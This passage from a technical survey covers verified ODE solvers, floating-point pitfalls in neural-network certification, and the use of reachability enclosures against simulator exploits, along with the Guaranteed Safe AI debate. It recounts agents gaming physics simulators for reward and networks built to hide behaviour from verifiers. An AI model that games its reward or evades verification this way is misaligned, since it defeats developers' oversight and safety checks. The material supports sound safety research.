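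The user also has to check that the safety statement describes the right problem. This is much easier than reading the certificate. For the Van der Pol oscillator, the statement contains only two equations, a starting box, a time limit and the condition y < 2.75.

### Verifying the solver instead

Immler verified a complete solver in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant with a small trusted core. His solver combines affine arithmetic with a Runge–Kutta method and can also enclose Poincaré maps and derivatives. Only about 3,000 of the roughly 51,000 lines of definitions and proofs are specific to the Lorenz system, so most of the work can be reused for other equations.

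He used the solver to check the numerical part of Tucker's proof. The program divides half of the trapping region into 400 groups of starting states, and the other half follows by symmetry. For each group, it encloses the next return to the section and verifies that the states land in the region. It also bounds how strongly the flow stretches small differences, which is needed to prove chaos. The run took 132 hours of processor time, or about six and a half hours on 22 cores. Tucker's C++ program took about 30 hours on a single core of another machine.

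Immler's result does not cover the whole theorem. It assumes the bounds from Tucker's handwritten analysis near the origin and leaves out the argument from the numerical bounds to the existence of the attractor. Like the Lean checker, the solver runs as compiled code, so its results depend on the compiler.

Verified solvers tend to be slower and less capable than the best unverified ones. On the Laub–Loomis problem with a starting box of ±0.01, Immler's verified solver took 51 seconds, Flow* took 10 and CORA took 2.9. With a starting box of ±0.1, the enclosure from Immler's solver grew out of control at about t = 9, while Flow* and CORA reached the required t = 20. Immler's solver uses software arithmetic instead of the processor's floating-point instructions, and Immler chose methods that were easy enough to verify.

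Another approach is to extract programs from proofs written in Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq. Park and Thies do this in *A Coq Formalization of Taylor Models and Power Series* and run the programs with AERN, a Haskell library that computes real numbers without rounding errors. Their guarantee depends on AERN behaving as the proofs assume. *Computing Solutions for Systems of Multivariate Ordinary Differential Equations in Rocq* (Thies, 2026) covers systems with several variables.

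For fast-changing research tools, checking each result with a certificate checker seems better than using a verified solver, because developers can change the solver freely without revising proofs each time. The drawback is that each result needs a separate check, which it may fail, whereas users of a verified solver don't have to check each run. The current checker covers only polynomial equations without jumps or varying disturbances, and it can't yet check CORA's zonotopes or DynIbex's Runge–Kutta enclosures. It therefore can't check most of the traffic, contact and neural-network results in earlier sections.

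### Networks verified in exact arithmetic

A neural-network controller adds another gap, because the verifier usually treats the network as a function of real numbers when it actually runs in floating point. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, lists CORA and NNV among the tools that assume real arithmetic.

Murray tested a formally verified program that certifies image classifiers. A certificate guarantees that no change smaller than ε to an image can change the network's answer. The program computes how fast the gap between the top class and each other class can shrink as the image changes, and accepts the image if every gap is large enough. It uses exact fractions, so its own computation has no rounding errors.

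For three normally trained networks, Murray found false certificates only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search at the usual radii, 0.141 to 0.3, found none among the test images. He then altered the weights of the handwritten-digit network to add one million to each value in the last hidden layer and subtract the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, this changes almost nothing. But single-precision numbers near one million are 1/16 apart, so the rounding errors grew by about six orders of magnitude.

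The altered network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before. The verified program certified 9,549 of the 10,000 images, and Murray found counterexamples to 24 of those certificates. On two other networks with similar changes, he refuted 204 and 370 certificates. These counts are lower bounds, because the search can miss counterexamples.

Murray's remedy is to require the gap to exceed a bound on the rounding error as well. This stricter test rejected every certificate for which he had a counterexample. On the digit network, it reduced the share of images that were both certified and correctly classified only from 95.4% to 95.2%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the share fell from 36.0% to 17.0%. Measuring the network's rounding errors in higher precision raised it to 27.5%. Murray verified the theory in Rocq, but the Python program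 that applies it is unverified.

A rounding bound also has to match how the network will run. George and colleagues give the example of (1 + 2⁻⁹)(1 - 2⁻⁹) - 1 in a format with 16 significant bits. The result is -2⁻¹⁸ if the processor rounds only once, at the end, but 0 if it also rounds the product. Graphics processors may also add the same numbers in different orders, which can change the result.

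In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that exploit such differences. One contains the sum 2²⁴ + 1 - 2²⁴, which is 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision, and uses the result to switch its behaviour. The network classified 98.11% of images correctly in one precision and 0.11% in the other. Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers in ten configurations, and none detected the hidden behaviour.

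They also built a network that misbehaves only when numbers are added in one of a few rare orders. None of the verifiers detected this either, although the behaviour never appeared in the eight computing environments tested. A verifier could cover the real computation if it used the same precision, rounding and order of operations, but the developer would then have to keep all three fixed after the proof.

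A tool could account for a controller's rounding error by adding it to the set of possible actions, much as it adds a disturbance. For a normally trained network, this would probably widen the set by a negligible amount. The tool would still need a proven bound on the rounding error, because Murray's altered network shows that a network can be highly accurate and still have large rounding errors.

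### Random tests and optimizers

In the Flow* example, the solution exceeds the limit that Flow* reported as safe only if it starts within about 4.8 × 10⁻⁸ of 9/8. The starting interval is 0.25 wide, so a random test has about a one in five million chance of finding the violation. An optimizer that maximizes x moves straight to 9/8 and finds it.

The violation is tiny, and few models of real machines are accurate to seven decimal places. A developer could allow for this error by lowering the permitted limit by a millionth. But choosing a margin requires some idea of how large the tool's errors can get, and two examples on one equation don't provide that.

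Murray's experiment shows how much the choice of cases matters. The number of false certificates found at the usual radii rose from zero to hundreds, although the verifier was the same and the networks' accuracy hardly changed. He designed the weights deliberately, so this does not show that ordinary training would find them. But rewarding an optimizer for passing a verifier could push it toward such weights, and random tests of normal networks would not reveal the problem.

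For problems that the Lean checker supports, developers can use a fast tool during the search and check a certificate only for the final candidate. The longest check took about half an hour, which is acceptable once but not for thousands of candidates. If the fast tool had wrongly reported the final candidate as safe, the check would reject it. If the search has favoured candidates on which the fast tool is wrong, the developers will have to correct the tool and search again.

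## Can enclosures make a world model safe from discretization exploits?

A correct enclosure contains the exact solution of the differential equation, so it rules out energy or missed collisions that exist only in a simulator. Enclosures are therefore a natural defence against discretization exploits, but their guarantees apply to the real system only as far as the equation describes it. Agents have exploited wrong equations as well as coarse time steps.

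### Recorded exploits

The clearest discretization exploits are old and come from evolutionary computation, which improves designs through mutation and selection. In the 1990s, Karl Sims's creatures swam at unrealistic speeds because Euler's method added energy when they twitched. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* also describes soft robots, evolved by Cheney and colleagues, that changed the simulator's time step. The simulator took shorter steps for bodies with more cells, which it treated as less stable. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, so the steps were long and the lowest cells sank into the ground between collision tests. The engine then pushed these cells out, which added energy that let the robots vibrate across the floor.

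A simple model shows why long steps helped. Suppose a cell of mass m hits the ground at speed v, and the ground pushes back like a spring of stiffness k. In the worst case, the simulator tests for contact just before the cell arrives. By the next test, a time h later, the cell has sunk a distance vh without resistance, and the spring holds energy ½k(vh)². This spurious energy is h²k/m times the cell's kinetic energy, so doubling the step quadruples it. The developers responded by adding damping at the ground, requiring larger bodies and changing how the simulator chose its step.

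Trained agents have exploited simulators too, but the cause is often less clear. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of unexpected AI behaviour, including a hide-and-seek experiment (Baker and colleagues, 2020) that used MuJoCo, a physics engine common in robotics research. The hiders learned to push ramps into a corner at an angle that forced the ramps through the wall, where the seekers couldn't use them. Baker and colleagues attribute this to MuJoCo's contact physics, which could mean that the time steps were too long or that the wall was too soft. The seekers learned to stand on a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter. This worked because the model let agents push themselves along without touching the ground, so shorter time steps would not have prevented it.

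More recent reports describe similar behaviour but do not trace it to the time step. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) mentions "physics exploits" in two MuJoCo walking tasks, such as unnatural joint vibrations that increase forward speed. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists the time step, collision geometry, solver tolerance and contact softness among the settings that determine which numerical errors an optimizer can find.

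A simulator can make large errors that an optimizer could exploit. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu et al., 2026) describes a robot policy that had correctly placed a can in a basket when the physics engine PhysX reported a false overlap between the can and the basket wall. The engine removed the overlap within one 4 ms step, and the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 m/s. On five tasks with thin-walled containers, 40 of the policy's 44 failures included such an ejection. These errors usually hurt the policy, so they are not exploits. But if the task had been to throw the can as far as possible, training would have favoured a policy that triggered them.

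### Truncation error or a wrong equation?

Developers can often tell whether a policy's advantage comes from truncation error by rerunning the policy with a shorter time step. If the advantage shrinks towards zero, it came from truncation error. If it remains, the exact solution has it too, so either the equation is wrong or the policy is good. *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (2025) shows truncation errors at contacts in MuJoCo and uses a small example to illustrate that shorter steps reduce them.

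The test can mislead if the engine's own rule depends on the time step. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the typical false overlap was 21.5 mm, and removing it within 4 ms requires a speed of 5.4 m/s. The overlap came from a fixed threshold in the collision detection, so shortening the step to 2 ms would leave the overlap unchanged and make the ejection worse by raising the required speed to 10.8 m/s.

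Shorter steps also give little protection if training continues. Halving the step halves the rate at which Euler's method adds energy to an oscillator, but an agent can restore that rate by oscillating 1.41 times as fast. The fiftyfold gain per second from the earlier example then occurs at ω = 28 instead of 20. A validated solver has to bound its error at every frequency, so fast motion makes it take more steps or fail, but doesn't make it produce a false proof.

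### The argument for enclosures and its conditions

Suppose a solver encloses the closed loop of policy and plant and finds that no trajectory enters the unsafe set before time T. The result is correct for the modelled system if four conditions hold:

1. The proof covers every moment up to T, not only the ends of the steps.
2. It concerns the differential equation, not the simulator's update rule.
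3. The controller model includes the real sampling times and delays.
4. The solver's enclosures are correct.

The exact solution then stays inside an enclosure that never touches the unsafe set. Errors in the training simulator can't affect this conclusion because the argument doesn't use that simulator. Similarly, if developers enclose the total reward in an interval and rank policies by its lower end, simulation errors can't give a policy a score above its true reward.

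If the proof covers only the ends of steps, tunneling returns. The soft robots' cells entered the ground in just this way.

Verifying the update rule brings back errors in the energy. For example, a crane load on a 9.8 m rope swings with angular frequency ω = 1 rad/s. The implicit Euler method uses the rate of change at the end of each step, which makes it very stable. With a time step of h seconds, it divides the energy of small swings by 1 + h² at every step. With h = 0.1, the simulated swing shrinks to 37% of its width in 20 seconds, whereas the exact swing without friction doesn't shrink. If the agent's task is to lower the load once the swing has halved, it could learn simply to wait, and a tool that verified the update rule would confirm that this works.

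An idealized controller lets an agent use reactions that the real machine can't perform. For the plant x' = u, the feedback u = -15x is stable if the controller reacts continuously. If it reads x every 0.1 s and holds its action until the next reading, each period multiplies x by 1 - 1.5 = -0.5, which is still stable. But if every action arrives one period late, the state follows

x_{n+1} = x_n - 1.5x_{n-1},

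and the oscillations grow by about 22% per period. Menlo's *Noise is all you need to bridge the sim-to-real locomotion gap* (2026), a robot developer's account of its work on walking, names late data packets and missed deadlines among the causes of real failures. A proof has to cover the full range of delays that the hardware can produce.

An incorrect solver creates a new exploit, because an optimizer can search for the cases in which the enclosure misses the true solution.

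### Covering errors in the equation

All four conditions can hold even if the equation describes the real system badly. A differential inclusion can cover the difference:

x' ∈ f(x) + W,

where W is a set of possible errors. If the real rate of change always equals f(x) plus some element of W, the real trajectory is a solution of the inclusion. An enclosure of all the inclusion's solutions therefore contains it.

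Even a small W can allow a large deviation. If no error in W exceeds ε and f has Lipschitz constant L, the real trajectory and the solution of x' = f(x) from the same starting state differ after time T by at most

(ε/L)·(e^(LT) - 1).

With ε = 0.01, L = 2 and T = 3, this is 0.005 · 402.4, or about 2.0. Without amplification, the same error would add up to only 0.03. To keep the deviation below 0.1 for three time units, the developer would need a model about twenty times as accurate, with ε of about 0.0005.

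The system x' = 2x reaches this bound exactly if the error stays at 0.01. The system x' = -2x has the same Lipschitz constant, but its trajectories converge, so the deviation never exceeds 0.005. The logarithmic norm distinguishes these two cases, and a solver that uses convergence can give a much tighter enclosure. A controller that strongly stabilizes the plant therefore makes it easier to cover model error.

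The hard part is finding a W that remains valid for an optimized policy. Suppose a developer models a vehicle as v' = u and ignores an air resistance of 0.01v². At speeds up to 1 m/s the error is at most 0.01, and tests at those speeds would support W = [-0.01, 0.01]. At 10 m/s the error is a hundred times as large. An agent rewarded for speed would leave the tested range, and the proof would no longer apply. The developer can prevent this by adding the speed limit to the property to be proved. If the enclosure computed with this W never exceeds 1 m/s, W was valid throughout the run.

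Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, warns that predictive accuracy alone does not establish a world model's safety. For example, Dharna and colleagues recount a 2018 experiment in which Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller inside a learned model of the video game Doom, and the controller found a way to move that kept the monsters' fireballs from forming. This trick does not work in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such policies usually visit states far from the training data, where the model is wrong. Enclosing the learned model would not have helped, because the flaw was in the model's predictions, not in the time steps.

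### Testing a model against measurements

Developers can choose W from recordings of the real system. A model is reachset-conformant if, at every time step, its reachable set contains every output that the real system can produce under the same conditions. According to *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024), conformance is necessary and sufficient for transferring safety properties from the model to the system. It is sufficient because the system can't produce a dangerous output unless the model can too, and necessary because any output that the model can't produce might be a dangerous one.

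*Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026) ranks reachset conformance as the weakest of three relations. A stronger one, trace conformance, requires that the model can produce each whole sequence of outputs. For example, suppose the model's output stays at either 1 or -1 forever, while the real output alternates between them. The model is reachset-conformant because its reachable set is {-1, 1} at every step. It correctly shows that the output never reaches 2, but wrongly suggests that the output never changes sign. Reachset conformance is enough for avoiding a dangerous state, and it can often be achieved with a smaller W.

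Developers can also combine conformant models of parts into a conformant model of a larger system, which could spare them from recording every combination of parts. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) develops this approach.

Recordings can refute conformance but can't prove it in general, because they contain only a finite number of runs. They also usually consist of measurements at separate moments, so they could miss a short peak between two measurements. And they cover only the behaviour that occurred during recording. When Tang and Althoff's robot hit the board faster than in the original recordings, some measurements fell outside the enclosures. For a trained agent, the recordings should therefore include motions that the final policy makes.

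Switching to a tighter reachability tool after the conformance test can also prevent a safety proof from transferring to the real system. The test's looser enclosure may contain measurements that the model itself can't reach, and the tighter tool would exclude them. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* therefore requires the final proof to use the same reachability algorithm as the conformance test, or a more conservative one.

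### What a contact law proves about real contact

An enclosure of a physics engine's contact law proves only what follows from that law. *Physical AI* gives the example of Incremental Potential Contact, a method that guarantees, under its assumptions, that simulated soft bodies never pass through each other. This guarantee does not cover the stiffness, damping or friction of a particular sponge. The survey also warns that a soft contact model can let a part slide into a tight hole where the real part would jam. A sound proof would then confirm that the part fits in the model, but this result would not hold for the real metal part.

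Zhou and colleagues show how much the choice of contact law matters. They placed the same can in the same basket in 300 positions, without a robot. PhysX ejected the can in 91% of the positions. MuJoCo, which removes overlaps gradually, ejected it in 5% with its default setting and in 42% with a faster one. PhysX's response to a false overlap also depends on the step size, so it doesn't correspond to any fixed differential equation that a solver could enclose.

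A useful proof therefore has to cover a range of contact laws. Suppose a ball falls from 1 m and keeps between 70% and 90% of its speed at each bounce. It rises to between 0.49 and 0.81 m after the first bounce and between 0.12 and 0.53 m after the third. If the law allows several outcomes for the same impact, the enclosure has to contain all of them. The resulting bounds are wider than those for one exact law, but they are much more likely to hold for a real ball.

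### Certifying a finished policy

Developers can train a policy in an ordinary fast simulator and enclose its behaviour only after training. The neural-network competition works this way. A policy that depends on a discretization exploit should fail this check.

But when a proof fails, the developer can't tell whether the policy relied on an exploit or the enclosure was too wide, as CORA's was in the docking benchmark. Conservatism doesn't affect what a single policy learns in this setting, because training has already finished. However, if developers train many policies and keep the ones that pass, they will tend to select policies that are easy to verify, such as those that move slowly or react weakly to small changes.

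### Checking plans at run time

A robot can also check each plan just before executing it. The enclosure then starts from the current measured state and only has to cover a short time, so model error has less time to grow. In the earlier example, model error allowed a deviation of 2.0, but over half a second the same error allows less than 0.009. If the check fails, the robot continues with a fallback it has already verified, such as braking. Liu and Althoff use this kind of check for contact forces on people.

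In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* (2022), the safety layer projects an agent's proposed action onto the set of safe actions instead of rejecting it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis* (2022) represents the reachable states with constrained zonotopes, which let a linear program check a plan for collisions.

A conservative check can change what the agent learns. For example, suppose a robot 0.6 m wide has to pass through a 0.9 m doorway. If the enclosure adds 0.2 m on each side, it covers a width of 1.0 m, and the check rejects every plan to go through. An agent that trains with the check switched on will learn to take another route. Reducing the excess to 0.1 m per side would make the doorway usable again. If developers add the check only after training, the agent may keep choosing the doorway and the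 robot may keep stopping in front of it. The robot would then be safe but useless, as it would probably also be if the agent had learned its plans from a simulator's errors.

### Rewarding verifiability in training

Training can instead favour policies that are easy to enclose. *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller et al., 2024) surrounds each observed state with a small box that represents possible measurement errors, then passes the box through the policy network as a zonotope to enclose the possible actions. The training objective rewards good actions and penalizes the logarithm of the enclosure's width. With the resulting agents, verification tools could handle input errors up to nine times as large as with agents from standard training. This fits the faster proof for the set-trained network in the navigation benchmark.

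The penalty favours weaker reactions. For the plant x' = u with controller u = -kx, a measurement error of up to ε changes the action by up to kε, so the penalty pushes k down. A lower k also makes the agent slower to correct a disturbance. The state falls to a tenth of its starting value in 1.15 time units with k = 2, but takes 2.3 with k = 1. Weaker reactions might discourage exploits that depend on rapidly changing actions, although the method is designed for measurement errors.

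During this training, the environment still executes a single action, the centre of the enclosure, and returns an ordinary reward and next state. If the environment is a simulator with time-step errors, those errors can still increase the reward. Developers could remove the incentive to exploit them by also enclosing the plant's motion and training on the lower bound on the reward, but they would have to compute an enclosure for every training step, or at least many.

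*Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) extends set-based training to a robot policy that uses a camera. It places a calibrated set around the network's internal representation of an image, rather than enclosing all possible images, and encloses the actions that can result. The guarantee is therefore probabilistic.

The competition and the experiments by Wendl and colleagues test safety and robustness to input errors. They don't show whether an agent that actively searches for time-step errors could get past an enclosure. The case for using enclosures against such agents therefore rests mainly on the mathematical argument and on how well developers can satisfy its conditions.

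### The debate over verified world models

Dalrymple and colleagues make a much broader case for proofs about world models in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They want powerful AI systems to come with a quantitative safety guarantee, which requires three components: a world model, a safety specification that describes acceptable outcomes in that model, and a verifier that checks whether the system meets the specification. The guarantee can be a proof or a bound on the probability of harm.

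Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 and verifiers from 0 to 10. A correct flowpipe proof would reach level 9 as a verifier, because it establishes that the probability of failure in the model is zero. But a world model that is a trained black box reaches only level 1, so a rigorous proof can rest on a weak model. To strengthen the model, they ask that it overestimate the range of possible effects where feasible, as W does. For people, whom nobody can predict exactly, they suggest verifying safety for every behaviour in a chosen set.

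They also give a formula for how the remaining model error affects safety. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that the verifier has proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 - ε)ⁿ. For 4,000 steps, this bound is 99.6% if ε is one in a million and 1.8% if ε is one in a thousand. The value of ε must hold for the policy being verified. Training can favour states where the model is wrong, and the error rate there may be far above the average in earlier tests.

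Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. In his example, engineers verified properties of the Perseverance rover's onboard software but had no proof that its 2021 landing on Mars would succeed. According to an analysis he cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions. He adds that the threats people worry about most involve human bodies and societies, for which nobody has a sufficiently precise model or enough data about the starting state.

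In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time examining specific threats directly.

Nora Ammann answers both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a model has to be sound but not exact. For example, it can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself. She also cites Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, whose developers approximated the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs, accurately enough for the robot to beat most human players. She acknowledges that this approximation has no certified error bound, and suggests that a monitor could compare it with real data and switch to a backup controller if the two diverge.

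She also proposes verifying only a short time ahead. The proof then has to show that the backup controller could still bring the system to safety after the next two steps, not that the main controller is safe forever. She limits the approach to well-understood domains without dominant chaotic dynamics, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and does not recommend it for chatbots. In reply to Dickson, Martinez Suñe adds that the approach does not require a zero failure rate, because the specification can include a probability of harm.

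One commenter on Ammann's post calls it "risible" to claim that useful sound models are feasible, and argues that a real guarantee would make run-time monitoring pointless. The argument about monitoring is weak, because the guarantee depends on the model error staying within W, which a monitor can check. Whether useful sound models are feasible depends on the domain. Engineers can find a small W that holds for a ball in flight, but it is hard to see how anyone would begin to find one for human psychology, which another commenter raises.

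Dickson's objection has little force when applied to discretization exploits, because time steps are part of the symbol system and a proof can deal with them completely. The objection does apply fully to worn gears, unusual friction and the behaviour of people.

Later proposals give learning a larger role. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should learn models open to formal analysis and refine them as they encounter new situations. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's 2026 programme plan for the British research funding agency ARIA, accepts that a direct proof for a neural-network controller may be intractable. It proposes training a network to find a certificate, such as a Lyapunov function, that a small trusted program can check. The plan also includes run-time monitoring.

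ARIA has put £59 million into this programme, but the programme's priorities have changed. David Dalrymple, then its director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI had advanced faster than expected and that the tools would no longer focus narrowly on controlling physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency has since dropped a planned funding call for applications that combine software with physical machinery, and now concentrates on cybersecurity. Existing projects on such applications will continue to their planned end. The programme's main demonstrations will therefore probably concern software, where the central problem is usually not a differential equation.
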